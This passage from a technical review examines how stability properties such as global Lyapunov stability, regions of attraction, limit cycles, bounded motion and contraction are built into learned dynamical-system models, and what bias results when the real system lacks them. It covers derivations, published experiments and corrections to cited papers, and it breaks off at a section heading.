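A quadratic V fails for this system. The second equation gives x₂(t) = x₂(0)e^(−t), and substituting this into the first shows that a trajectory starting at (k, k) reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. From (10, 10), for example, it travels to about (8,100, 1), more than 500 times as far from the origin, before it turns back. A quadratic V grows like k² at the starting point and like e^(2(k−1)) at the later one, so for large k it must rise along the trajectory. Ahmadi (2012), in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*,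 likewise compares V at two points to rule out polynomials of every degree.

The calculation uses only the fact that V lies between two quadratic bowls, so it rules out every such V. The system is globally stable, but no model class with Manek and Kolter's global bound contains it.

Real data come from a bounded region, where the restriction is milder. Ahmadi and Parrilo's *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem that a polynomial system with a locally exponentially stable equilibrium has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions, but the polynomial may need a high degree. Ahmadi's *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) showed that for any degree, some stable two-variable system with only cubic terms needs a higher one. Such a system looks the same at every scale, so a quadratic Lyapunov function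 that fails far from the origin also fails close to it.

Ahmadi conjectured that stable systems whose terms all have the same degree have a polynomial Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a counterexample in two variables. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) constructs a two-variable system of degree seven, with terms of different degrees, that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even near the equilibrium. These results do not rule out a neural V, but they show that simple equations can need complicated Lyapunov functions.

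### Why more data and larger networks do not remove the bias

More data reduce the error from a finite sample, and a larger nominal network reduces the error from its limited flexibility. Neither lowers the minimum error achievable with the best available V. In the example ẋ = −x + x³, a globally stable model's mean squared error cannot fall below 0.301, however many states the experimenter records between −1.5 and 1.5. The designer can lower that limit only by changing the assumption. This means requiring a weaker property if the true system is not globally stable, reducing α if the required rate is too fast, or choosing V from a wider class of functions if it is too restricted. A larger network for V helps only in the last case, and only if it can represent shapes that the smaller one could not.

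With few data, the bias may not even appear in the training error. Take the system ẋ = x in the plane, which runs away from the origin everywhere, and record its velocity at a finite number of separate states. A flexible V of the form ‖Ψ(x)‖² can fold its level sets around each of these states so that, just there, moving outward reduces V. Since Ψ is invertible, V still has a single minimum. The bound is then zero at every recorded state, and a globally stable model can reproduce every measurement of a completely unstable system. (In one dimension there is no room for such folds. In any dimension a convex V cannot make them, because it always rises in the outward direction.)

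As recordings fill the gaps in the data, V needs more folds. V cannot decrease along an entire trajectory that starts near the origin and travels far away, because it is near zero at the start and large at the end. So the constrained model's training error rises as the data become denser, which reveals a bias that more data do not remove.

Test data can reveal this bias only in the regions they cover. If the training and test data for ẋ = −x + x³ all lie between −0.9 and 0.9, the training and test errors can both be zero while the predicted ẋ at x = 1.5 has the wrong sign. This limitation matters because people usually build in stability to control how the model behaves away from the data.

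After training, a modeller can use the lower bound as a partial check by computing it at held-out recorded states, with the measured velocity in place of f. Values well above the measurement noise mean that the real system violates the learned certificate at those states. Small values don't show whether the system satisfies the certificate at states that nobody has visited.

### What the HardNet theorem proves

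Min and Azizan (2024) prove in *HardNet* that hard constraints need not reduce a network's ability to represent targets that satisfy them. Their claim that the construction "provably does not overconstrain the model" applies only to such targets, so it does not conflict with the examples above.

HardNet is a final layer that enforces one or more conditions of the form

b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x)

on the output y, where the matrix A and the limits b_l and b_u may depend on the input x. With a single one-sided condition, it is Manek and Kolter's projection. The designer supplies A and the limits. For every x, some output must satisfy all the conditions, and the rows of A(x) must be linearly independent. If A is also continuous and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, Min and Azizan prove universal approximation: whenever plain networks can approximate a class of functions as closely as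 desired, networks with the HardNet layer can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the conditions.

For a single condition, projection moves the nominal output closer to the target velocity whenever the target lies in the allowed halfspace and the nominal output does not. In the triangle formed by the target, the nominal output and its projection, the angle at the projection is at least 90 degrees, so the side from the target to the nominal output is the longest. If the target lies outside the halfspace, this argument fails, and projecting an exact nominal model moves its output away from the target by the minimum error derived above.

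In one of Min and Azizan's experiments, building correct constraints into a network reduced its error. They trained networks on 50 samples of a one-variable function, with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, and tested them on inputs between −2 and 2. The constraints ruled out regions that the true function avoids. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one with a soft penalty. The true function satisfied the constraints by design, so the experiment does not test what happens when they are wrong.

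*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the rows be independent. Its layer projects the output onto the boundaries of different subsets of the conditions, discards the results that violate any condition, and keeps the one nearest the original output. This allows any number of conditions, but the theorem still assumes that A and the limits are given and continuous, and that some output satisfies every condition. When the robot is behind the disc, ∇V and ∇h are parallel, so HardNet's assumption fails, and no velocity meets both conditions, so CAffNet's assumption fails too.

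Neither theorem covers a dynamics model with a learned V, as Harting and colleagues point out. In HardNet's notation, the decrease condition has A(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀ and an upper limit of −αV(x), and both change during training. The theorem would apply if V were fixed in advance and certified the true system at rate α, but the chosen class may not contain such a V. If V has a critical point away from the equilibrium, no velocity satisfies the condition there. Even a perfect V has zero gradient at the equilibrium, which violates HardNet's assumption that the rows of A(x) are linearly independent.

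The failure at the equilibrium harms accuracy the least. The triangle argument holds however small ∇V is, so projection still brings the output closer to a target that satisfies the condition. But the model becomes less smooth near the equilibrium, unless the nominal model vanishes there as described earlier.

Showing that V exists is the harder problem. A theorem for a learned certificate has to establish that the true system has a suitable V, that the network can approximate it, and that an approximate V gives nearly the right projection. For the last step, the approximation must match the gradient of V as well as its value, because the layer corrects along the gradient. Harting and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for locally exponentially stable systems, using a different projection layer. No such theorem can cover a system that lacks the property the layer enforces.

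## What if the system has a limited region of attraction, several resting states or a cycle?

The minimum error derived above arises when a certificate requires a property that the real system lacks. One remedy is to require a weaker property. For example, an oscillator never comes to rest, but its trajectories may all converge to a closed loop, called a limit cycle. A model can be built so that its trajectories converge to a loop instead of a point.

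### Convergence to a loop or a line

Takeishi and Kawahara (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, replaced the resting point in Manek and Kolter's construction with a set S, such as a circle or a plane. Their Lyapunov function grows with distance from S:

V(z) = σ(q(z) − q(p)) + ε‖z − p‖²,

where p is the point of S nearest to z, q is an input-convex network and σ is a convex, non-decreasing function with σ(0) = 0. V is zero on S and rises along the straight line from p through z, so it has no stray minima. The projection layer then works as before. On S itself the gradient of V vanishes and the layer imposes nothing, so a second correction removes any part of the velocity that points off S. The paper's argument assumes that S is convex. A circle is not, but the argument still holds everywhere except at the centre, where all points of the circle are equally near.

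Designers rarely know the exact shape of a limit cycle. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore represent the cycle as a circle in a latent space with coordinates z = φ(x), where φ is an invertible network. They learn φ from data, which determines the cycle's shape in the original coordinates x.

The published formula for returning to the original coordinates is wrong. If the latent velocity is v, the chain rule gives ẋ = Dφ(x)⁻¹v, where Dφ is the Jacobian of φ. The paper instead uses ẋ = φ⁻¹(v), which treats a velocity as a state. Suppose φ(x) = x + 1 and the latent system is ż = −z, which settles at z = 0. The original system should then settle at x = −1, but the paper's formula gives ẋ = −x − 2, which settles at −2. The two formulas agree if φ is the identity or another linear map without an offset, so the stability proof holds in those cases but not in general.

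Even with the correct formula, the model's trajectories are guaranteed to converge to the loop but not to keep moving around it. If the predicted velocity is zero somewhere on the loop, a trajectory can stop there.

### From a known circle to a fluid flow

The simplest test system circles the origin at constant angular speed while its distance r from the origin follows ṙ = r − r³, so it settles on the unit circle. Takeishi and Kawahara gave the model this circle in advance and trained it on four trajectories of 20 steps each. On 20 new trajectories, the model's long-run predictions had a lower average error than an unconstrained network's.

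The built-in property is false at one point of this system, the centre, because a state that starts there stays there. The resulting bias is tiny. If V consists only of its distance term and α is 0.01, as in the paper, the true velocities violate the decrease condition only within about 0.005 of the centre.

The Van der Pol oscillator was harder because its limit cycle has no formula. The model learned the cycle's shape from velocities on a 20 × 20 grid of states and again had lower long-run errors than the unconstrained network. Without the latent transformation, V did not match the cycle.

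The largest test used fluid flowing past a cylinder. The flow starts near an unstable steady state and develops into a regular train of vortices, which is a limit cycle. Takeishi and Kawahara compressed each snapshot from 89,351 numbers to 26 and trained on 600 snapshots that ended just before the cycle. When they started the trained model near the cycle, it oscillated plausibly, though slightly out of phase. An unconstrained network and a model built to converge to a single point both failed to reproduce the cycle.

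Only images support this last result, without an error measure. The validation data, which determined the network sizes and when to stop training, also included the final transition to the cycle. The equation for the latent set, z₁² + z₂² = r², describes a circle if there are two latent variables, but a cylinder if there are 26, so the guarantee doesn't cover the other 24.

One of the paper's examples shows what happens when the weaker property is false too. The system is

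ẋ₁ = x₁(1 − x₂),  ẋ₂ = x₁²,

and every point on the line x₁ = 0 is a resting state. The paper describes all of them as stable and builds in convergence to the line. But x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² never changes along a trajectory, so each trajectory follows an arc around the point (0, 1). A state that starts at (0.01, 0), almost on the line, travels out to about (1, 1) before it returns to the line near (0, 2). Resting states with x₂ below 1 are therefore unstable. V is nearly zero at the start of this trajectory and at least ε halfway along it, so no V of this form can decrease all the way. Takeishi and Kawahara count the experiment as a success because the learned V falls toward the line, but the architecture ensures that V is lowest there. They did not measure prediction error on this system.

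### Why the required decrease must vanish at the edge

A system that settles at one point from only some starting states needs a different change. If a level set of V follows the edge of the region of attraction, V has to stay constant there, but Manek and Kolter's condition still demands a decrease of αV. Harting and colleagues replace it with a condition based on an equation of the Soviet mathematician V. I. Zubov:

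∇V(x)ᵀf(x) = −‖∇V(x)‖ ω(x)(1 − V(x)²).

Here ω is a learned function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. V therefore decreases inside the region (V < 1), stays constant on its edge (V = 1) and increases outside it (V > 1).

The Zubov projection layer enforces this equation exactly. With n = ∇V/‖∇V‖ as the uphill direction, its output is

f = f̂ − n(nᵀf̂) − n ω(1 − V²).

The second term removes the component of the nominal velocity along ∇V, and the third replaces it with a downhill speed of ω(1 − V²). This layer makes that replacement everywhere, whereas Manek and Kolter's changes the velocity only where it violates the condition. The nominal network therefore supplies only the motion along the level sets of V.

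The system ẋ = −x + x³ settles at 0 only from states between −1 and 1. To model it, one can take V = x² and ω = |x|/(1 + x²). The model's inward speed is then ω(1 − x⁴) = |x|(1 − x²), which matches the true system at every x. At x = 1.5 this speed is −1.875, so the model moves outward at 1.875, as the real system does. A globally stable model could not move outward there.

### Why the region is exactly V < 1

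Write φ(x) for ‖∇V(x)‖ω(x), which is positive away from the origin. Along a trajectory of the model,

d(1 − V)/dt = φ(1 + V)(1 − V).

The solution is 1 − V(t) = (1 − V(0)) e^(∫φ(1+V)dt). The exponential is positive, so 1 − V never changes sign. If V starts below 1, it stays below 1, and since V keeps falling and has no critical point except the origin, the trajectory converges to the origin. If V starts at 1 or above, it never falls below 1, so the trajectory never reaches the origin. The argument holds only if the set V < 1 is bounded, which the architecture ensures, and the equation holds exactly. An inequality would be enough to prove that states with V < 1 converge, but not to rule out convergence from elsewhere.

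The condition also permits a second resting state, provided V equals 1 there. The model can therefore have a pendulum at rest upright, which Manek and Kolter's condition forbids. The second resting state cannot be stable, however, because nearby states would have to converge to it. Some states near any point with V = 1 have V below 1 and converge to the origin instead.

### The approximation theorem

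Harting and colleagues prove that the layer can represent a broad class of real systems. The theorem assumes that f is continuously differentiable, and three times so near the origin, that f(0) = 0, and that every eigenvalue of the linearised system at the origin has a negative real part. The last condition makes the origin exponentially stable and excludes slow systems such as ẋ = −x³. Under these assumptions, the paper constructs a suitable V from the true trajectories:

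V(x) = tanh(∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt), where x(0) = x.

The integral is finite inside the region of attraction and grows without limit toward its edge, so V approaches 1 there. Its rate of change along a trajectory is −(1 − V²)‖x‖², which matches the required equation with ω = ‖x‖²/‖∇V‖. For ẋ = −x + x³ the formula gives V = x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 at x = ±1. (This is a different function from the x² used above, and both work.)

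It remains to show that networks close to the right functions give nearly the right velocity. Let V and ω be the functions just constructed, and let s = ω(1 − V²) be the true downhill speed. If the learned versions are V̂ and ŝ, the model's error at a state is at most

2‖f − f̂‖ + |s − ŝ| + 2(‖f‖/‖∇V‖)‖∇V − ∇V̂‖.

The ratio ‖f‖/‖∇V‖ stays bounded near the origin, even though both quantities vanish there, because exponential stability makes both shrink in proportion to ‖x‖. The error can therefore be made as small as desired on any closed, bounded subset of the region of attraction that surrounds the origin.

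The theorem assumes that the networks for f̂, V and ω can each approximate any required function. Harting and colleagues establish this only for f̂. Their V is ½‖g(x) − g(0)‖², where g is a bi-Lipschitz network of the kind Cheng and colleagues used, and their ω is a smoothed ReLU applied to a network, plus c‖x‖ with a small constant c. Nobody has proved that either form is general enough. The theorem also does not constrain the model outside the chosen subset, so the model's region of attraction could extend past the real one.

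### Learning where the edge is

The training data are trajectories that start on both sides of the true edge of the region of attraction. Harting and colleagues first train f̂ alone as an ordinary model, then train f̂, V and ω together. The prediction error counts only trajectories that start inside the learned region, where V is below 1, because the theorem guarantees accuracy only there. With this rule alone, training could lower the error by shrinking the learned region until little data remained inside.

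Two regularisers counteract this. The entry regulariser applies to recorded trajectories that start outside V < 1 and later enter it. Such a trajectory suggests that the region is too small, so the loss includes V − 1 at its starting state, and training lowers V there. The escape regulariser applies to trajectories that start inside and later leave. It adds 1 − V at the starting state to the loss, so training raises V there and shrinks the region. Both terms are zero when the learned region is the true one, so neither biases the model away from it.

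The experiments used three two-variable systems. Two were Van der Pol oscillators run backward in time, which turns the limit cycle into the edge of a region of attraction. The third was a model of two connected electrical machines,

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −0.5x₂ − (sin(x₁ + π/3) − sin(π/3)).

This is the pendulum with half the friction and a constant torque that holds it at 60°.

The learned regions classified 98.8%, 97.9% and 96.5% of test states correctly, compared with 93.3%, 84.8% and 64.8% for a sum-of-squares method that was given the equations. For the electrical machines, the learned region contained about 94% of the states that converge, while the sum-of-squares region contained only about 11%. But the sum-of-squares regions included no state that fails to converge. Of the states in the learned region for the machines, 3.3% were false positives, meaning that the model predicts a return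 to rest but the real system does not return. The share was 0.7% for the stiffer oscillator (μ = 3), and there were no false positives in the test for μ = 1. Harting and colleagues attribute these errors to the finite number of trajectories.

The next table gives the mean relative error of the predicted trajectories within the learned region.

| System | Harting and colleagues | Manek and Kolter | Cheng and colleagues |
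|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.603 | 2.920 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.524 | 0.571 | 22.243 |
| Two machines | 0.162 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

On the first oscillator, the globally stable model's trajectories cut across the loop, and its error was over 30 times that of the Zubov model. For μ = 3, the mean errors are close only because the Zubov model predicted a few trajectories very badly. Its median error was 0.078, compared with 0.653 for Manek and Kolter's model.

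The globally stable model did better on the electrical machines, where, as noted earlier, falsely assuming global stability reduces accuracy only slightly. It also had only the velocities to fit, whereas the Zubov model had to learn the region of attraction as well. A few bad trajectories raised the Zubov model's mean error here too, but its median error was also higher, at 0.014 against 0.002. Harting and colleagues suggest that the networks for V and ω need improvement. The comparison also favours the globally stable model because it leaves out states beyond the learned region, where that model would wrongly predict a return to rest.

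### Several resting states and hysteresis

The Zubov layer allows only one stable resting state, and the paper introducing it lists systems with several as an open problem. Sochopoulos and colleagues allow several by giving V more than one minimum, but Harting and colleagues point out that this does not identify which starting states lead to which minimum.

Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, use no Lyapunov function. Their model is

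ẋ = f(x)(x − g(x, u)),

where f and g are networks, the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, and every component of f is negative. Each state variable moves toward a target g that depends on the state and the input. The model is at rest wherever x = g(x, u), and this equation can have any number of solutions. With a single state variable, a resting state is exponentially stable exactly when the slope of g with respect to x is below 1 there.

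The guarantee is weaker than the paper's phrase "trajectory stability" suggests. If the output of g always lies in a box, a state on the upper face of the box has a target at or below it and cannot move out. The same holds for the other faces, so trajectories stay in the box. For one state variable and a constant input, this implies convergence, because a trajectory on a line cannot turn back and a bounded one must therefore settle. With two or more variables, trajectories need not converge. If f is a sufficiently large negative constant, the model can reproduce the circling oscillator above exactly, including its limit cycle. Griss Salas and King note that setting f = −1 and g equal to x plus the true velocity represents a wide range of systems, so the construction rules out little and introduces little bias.

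They tested it on systems with hysteresis, where the resting state depends on the history of the input. One example is ẋ = λ + x − x³, which has two stable resting states when λ is between about −0.385 and 0.385. If λ rises past the upper limit, the lower state disappears and the system jumps to the upper one, where it stays until λ falls below the lower limit. They trained the model on 2,601 trajectories, each lasting 0.25 time units, from a grid of starting states and values of λ. The model located both limits, and its simulations up to time 100 had an average normalised error of about 0.1%. Such short trajectories were enough because the grid sampled the velocity throughout the relevant range.

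The model also recovered both branches of resting states in a population model of the spruce budworm, an insect whose numbers can surge. The training set for a genetic switch with two state variables and four inputs had 50,625 trajectories. Even so, leaving out a tenth of the data for cross-validation sometimes removed an entire region of hysteresis, and the network failed to learn it. Griss Salas and King conclude that their current method needs dense observations across the range of inputs. They compared the model only with the true systems, so it's unclear whether the special form beats an ordinary network trained on the same data.

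A controller can also use the learned g to hold the system at a desired state x*, by adjusting the input u until g(x*, u) = x*. In 100 noisy simulations of the genetic switch, 99% of the final states differed from their targets by at most 5% of the system's overall range.

### Requiring only bounded motion

Chaotic systems never settle, and small differences between their trajectories grow exponentially, but many of them stay within a bounded set. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, build in only this last property. Their projection layer enforces

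∇V(x)ᵀf(x) ≤ −(V(x) − c),

where V is a learned quadratic function and c a learned positive constant. This is the barrier condition for h = c − V with γ = 1, so trajectories inside the ellipsoid V ≤ c stay there and those outside approach it. The gradient of V vanishes only at the ellipsoid's centre, where the condition holds automatically and the layer has nothing to correct.

Any larger c would also satisfy the condition, so the training loss includes the ellipsoid's volume to keep the estimate tight. If this penalty is too strong, it can shrink the ellipsoid until it excludes states that the real system visits, which creates a new bias.

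The property is true of the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified weather model that Tang and colleagues used as a test:

ẋᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + 8,  i = 1, …, 5,

with the indices wrapping around. For V = ‖x‖² the products cancel in the sum, which leaves V̇ + V = 320 − Σ(xᵢ − 8)². The condition therefore holds with c = 320. After training on four trajectories of 500 steps, an ordinary network's simulation diverged within 50,000 steps. The constrained model stayed bounded and reproduced the energy spectrum of the true system. A test on eight equations derived from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of turbulence, gave the same result. The guarantee does not ensure realistic chaos, since a model that comes to rest inside the ellipsoid also satisfies it. *ECO* (2025) uses the same condition in a later method for learning chaotic dynamics.

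### Why global contraction excludes these systems

Contraction is the opposite choice, because it demands more than convergence to a point. Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, build it into a model of the form ẋ = A(x)(x − x*), with

A = −PᵀP + (Q − Qᵀ) − αI,

where neural networks produce the matrices P and Q. Let e = x − x*. The term Q − Qᵀ contributes nothing to eᵀAe, so ½ d‖e‖²/dt = −‖Pe‖² − α‖e‖². The distance to x* therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). A theorem from earlier work then shows that on any closed, bounded set containing x*, the distance between any two trajectories also shrinks, if one measures distance in a suitable way that varies with the state.

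In this basic form, the model excludes even some stable linear systems. Jaffe and colleagues give the example ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂. At (1, 1) the velocity is (3, −1), which increases the distance from the origin, so the model cannot match it. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 4 makes the distance fall along every trajectory, so the model can then represent the system. The full method learns such a change of coordinates with an invertible network trained together with the dynamics.

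However, a change of coordinates cannot add a second resting state. Contraction rules one out for the same reason it rules out the pendulum. It also rules out a limit cycle, because one trajectory can follow another around the loop forever without catching up. Jaffe and colleagues say that their method does not address systems with several fixed points, limit cycles or chaotic attractors. They suggest weaker properties for future models, such as contraction only within a region of attraction, or transverse contraction, which lets trajectories on a cycle keep their separation along it.

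### What the designer still has to know

All these models learn the details of their certificates from data, but the designer chooses the type of property before training. For example, gradient descent can resize and bend Takeishi and Kawahara's latent circle but cannot turn it into two separate resting states.

| Model | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Takeishi and Kawahara | Whether trajectories approach a loop, a torus, a plane or some other type of set |
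| Harting and colleagues | Where the resting state is, and that small disturbances from it die out exponentially |
| Griss Salas and King | A box that contains the motion, and that the system has resting states rather than cycles or chaos |
| Tang and colleagues | That all trajectories end up in a bounded set |
| Jaffe and colleagues | That there is exactly one resting state, whose position the model can learn |

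This knowledge sometimes comes from physics. For example, fluid dynamicists knew that the wake of a cylinder oscillates long before anyone fitted a neural network to it. The edge of a region of attraction is harder to know in advance. The escape regulariser can correct an overestimate of the region only if the data include trajectories that do not return to the resting state, and recording these on a physical machine requires letting it fail.

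## Do constrained models fit data better or worse in experiments?

In most published comparisons, the constrained model predicts new data better than the unconstrained one. But nearly all of these tests use systems that have the built-in property, so they can't measure how much accuracy is lost when a model wrongly assumes it. The backward Van der Pol oscillators, on which a globally stable model did badly, are a rare exception. A constraint can also reduce accuracy when the system does have the property, a problem engineers met when fitting linear models, long before anyone certified a neural network.

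### Linear models that were "too stable"

A linear model in discrete time has the form x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t. Its poles are the eigenvalues of A, which are complex numbers. A pole at distance r from zero multiplies its part of any disturbance by r at each step, and the pole's angle sets the frequency at which that part oscillates. The model is stable if every pole lies inside the unit circle, where r < 1. Within the circle, a pole's part of the disturbance dies out in a few steps if the pole is near zero, but lasts for many steps if it is near the circle.

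Resonance comes from poles near the unit circle. If someone pushes the system in time with its ringing, each push adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the response builds up to 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) times the effect of a single push, where r is the pole's distance from the origin. That factor is 100 for r = 0.99 but only 10 for r = 0.9, so moving a pole slightly inward removes most of a resonant peak.

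Umenberger and Manchester (2018), in *Specialized Interior Point Algorithm for Stable Nonlinear System Identification*, cite four works from 1995 to 2014 which observed that methods with guaranteed stability tend to produce models that are "too stable". To examine this effect, they simulated a flexible beam made of four links, with eight state variables, and fitted models of the same size using two methods that guarantee stability. Stable subspace identification, an established method, moved the poles well toward the centre of the unit circle, and the fitted model lost the resonant peaks. Lagrangian relaxation, the method they were developing, largely kept the peaks.

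Another experiment used forty random stable systems with eight state variables. Each system was driven with 400 steps of white noise, and the fitting was repeated eight times per system over four noise levels. Lagrangian relaxation had the lower error on new data in 86% of trials. In a harder test, the beam had six links and twelve state variables, but the models still had eight. Each resonant peak needs a pair of poles, so an eight-state model can represent at most four of the beam's six peaks. The model from Lagrangian relaxation captured four and passed reasonably well through the other two, while stable subspace identification again missed the resonance.

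Since both methods guaranteed stability, the guarantee alone cannot explain the lost peaks. The methods differ in what they minimise.

### One-step error and simulation error

Stable subspace identification minimises equation error, which is the error in predicting each recorded state from the one before it. Simulation error is the difference, at every step, between the recorded outputs and the model's outputs when it runs forward from the initial state using only the recorded inputs. Simulation error better reflects how people use a dynamics model, but it is harder to minimise because each simulated state depends on the parameters through all the earlier steps.

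The two errors respond differently to measurement noise. Suppose a system with one state variable follows x_{t+1} = 0.99x_t + u_t, its state has variance 1, and the measurements add noise with variance 0.01. (The beam test had the same signal-to-noise ratio.) Noise in the current measurement carries no information about the next state, so least squares gives the measurement slightly less weight and estimates the pole at 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98. This halves 1/(1 − r), from 100 to about 50, without any stability constraint. A simulation feeds no measurements into the model after the start. Their noise adds the same amount to every model's error on average, so it does not favour a smaller pole.

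Stable subspace identification makes the bias worse through a detail of its formulation. To keep the problem convex, it multiplies the model equation by an unknown weight p. For one state variable with pole a, it minimises

Σ p²(x_{t+1} − ax_t − bu_t)²  subject to  p(1 − a²) ≥ μ,

where μ is a small positive constant. The constraint excludes no stable value of a, but a pole near the unit circle requires a large p, and p² multiplies the error. With the smallest p allowed, the loss is the equation error times μ²/(1 − a²)². In the example above, this loss is lowest at a ≈ 0.72. A disturbance that takes 69 steps to halve in the real system halves in about two steps in the model. Without noise, the equation error is zero at the true pole, so the weighting does no harm. The bias comes from the way the constraint and the objective interact when the data are noisy.

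Lagrangian relaxation replaces the simulation error with an upper bound that is convex in the model's parameters. Let Δ_t be the difference between the simulated and the recorded state. In a simulation, Δ_{t+1} = aΔ_t + ε_t, where ε_t is the one-step error. The method allows any sequence Δ, even one that violates this equation. It adds a term to the simulation error that is zero whenever the equation holds, then takes the largest value over all sequences. Because the true sequence is among them, the result is never below the simulation error. For a nonlinear model, it bounds the simulation error linearised around the data. The computation time for this problem used to grow with the cube of the number of data points. Umenberger and Manchester reduced this to linear growth per iteration, which made these comparisons practical.

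The two beam experiments show that a better objective avoids most of the "too stable" bias. Neither included a linear model without a stability guarantee, so they do not measure how much the guarantee itself worsens the fit.

### Stability as regularisation

When data is scarce, a constraint can help by ruling out some models that would fit the noise. Sivaranjani and colleagues expect a model that respects known physics to generalise better, even if it is somewhat less accurate on the training data.

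Umenberger and Manchester's results broadly favour constrained models. They simulated two masses connected by springs that stiffen as they stretch, added measurement noise, and fitted polynomial models to 30 training sets of 1,000 time steps each. Their constraint is a form of contraction, so trajectories under the same input must converge. The simulated masses come to rest when no force acts on them, but the paper does not show that they meet this stronger condition. Systems with stiffening springs can fail to meet it, because under a strong periodic force they may settle into either of two oscillations.

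As the number of parameters rose from 271 to 1,785, the constrained models' error on new data kept falling and its variation between training sets did not increase, even though the largest model had nearly as many parameters as the 2,000 measurements it was fitted to. When models of the same form were fitted by equation error without a stability constraint, their median error also fell as they grew, but the variation became large, as overfitting would predict. These models lacked both the constraint and the bound on simulation error, so the experiment does not show which of the two prevented overfitting in the constrained models. Umenberger and Manchester credit both. The largest constrained model took 1,280 seconds to fit, compared with about 4 seconds for the unconstrained one.

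The same experiment included nonlinear autoregressive (NARX) models, which predict the next output from recent inputs and outputs and have no stability guarantee. In simulation, 73% of the polynomial NARX models diverged. The proportion of NARX models that diverged differed between the training and validation inputs, so a model that was stable on one input could still diverge on another. The only NARX variant with a median error close to the constrained model's used wavelets and an automatic search for useful model inputs. Its errors varied more, and it took about 30 times as long to fit. The search also chose different model inputs for different training sets, and none was chosen for all 30 sets.

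A final test used recorded data from two water tanks, with a pump filling the first and the first draining into the second. The constrained model and the best NARX model from a software tutorial had similar training errors, 0.000321 and 0.000362. On validation data, their errors were 0.00252 and 0.00491. The assumed property almost certainly holds here, because a fuller tank drains faster, so two different water levels approach each other under the same pump voltage. But the test used only one data set and one competing model, and the two models differed in much more than stability.

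### A stable transformer for systems it has not seen

*LILAD* comes closer to a controlled comparison. One transformer predicts the next state of an unfamiliar system from a prompt of 128 or 256 examples, each a state and its successor, and a second transformer computes V from the same prompt. Both train on 60 to 120 versions of a system with randomly drawn parameters, such as pendulums of different lengths. If a prediction violates V(x_{k+1}) ≤ 0.95V(x_k), the method shrinks it toward the origin, as Lawrence and colleagues do.

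The most informative baseline is a transformer that learns from prompts in the same way but has no V. A second baseline, MAML, adapts an ordinary network to the examples with a gradient step, and a third fits a stable linear model directly to them. For each system, the table gives the mean absolute error over 20 simulated trajectories, from five new versions of the system and four starting states.

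| System | State variables | Transformer with V | Transformer without V | MAML | Stable linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.065 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.17 |
| Five microgrids | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Epidemic in two populations | 8 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 1.049 |
| Heat with a reaction term | 100 | 0.060 | 6.354 | – | – |

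The errors varied widely between trajectories. On the pendulum, the standard deviations were 0.020 with V and 0.068 without it, several times the means. On the microgrids (small local power networks), the two transformers tied on this measure, and the one without V had the lower root-mean-square error, 0.009 against 0.012. The paper's explanation is that the constrained model was better at the steady state and slightly worse while approaching it. The stable linear model also had a guarantee but did worst on the epidemic, so a guarantee does not make up for a model class that cannot fit the data.

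All five systems settle at a resting state, except for a pendulum balanced upright. It was therefore fair to assume stability, but not always fair to assume the required rate of convergence. If V must fall by 5% at every step, then in the long run the distance from equilibrium has to fall by a factor of e about every 39 steps. With the paper's time step of 0.001, the slowest-decaying temperature pattern in the simulated heat system takes roughly 1,000 steps to fall by the same factor. The guarantee therefore requires the model to converge more than 20 times faster than the real system.

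The hundredfold advantage in the last row may partly reflect how well the constraint suits this data. The real temperatures end near zero and the constrained model must also go there, while the unconstrained model sometimes failed to converge. A model that predicted zero at every step might also score well, but the paper does not include one for comparison.

### Recovering equations from one noisy trajectory

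Li and Mitrai test whether a Lyapunov constraint helps recover a system's equations. Their method selects terms for the dynamics and the Lyapunov function V from lists of candidates. A mixed-integer solver finds the combination that best balances error and simplicity while satisfying the Lyapunov conditions at the training points. From one noise-free pendulum trajectory of 400 points, the method recovered the equations of motion and the mechanical energy in 2.7 seconds. When they allowed V only one term, the solver reported that no solution existed.

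The test with noise used the oscillator

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁³,  ẋ₂ = −x₂ − 3x₁ − 2x₂³.

This system is globally stable because V = x₁² + x₂² has the derivative V̇ = −2(x₁ + x₂)² − 4(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Li and Mitrai trained on a single trajectory of 600 points at four noise levels and compared their method with two sparse regressions that have no Lyapunov constraint. One of them, MIOSR, is close to their method without the constraint.

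The constrained model's error in the predicted velocities was up to a hundred times lower than the baselines'. The error was measured on a grid covering the state space, most of which a single trajectory never visits, so this is good evidence that a true constraint can improve extrapolation. With a noise standard deviation of 0.03, the constrained model still found the correct set of terms, while both baselines chose wrong ones. At 0.05, it found five of the six correct terms.

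The constraint may account for only part of the improvement. The constrained model was also about ten times more accurate on noise-free data, which should have been nearly enough to identify the equations without the constraint. The baselines used their software's default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### More data can favour the unconstrained network

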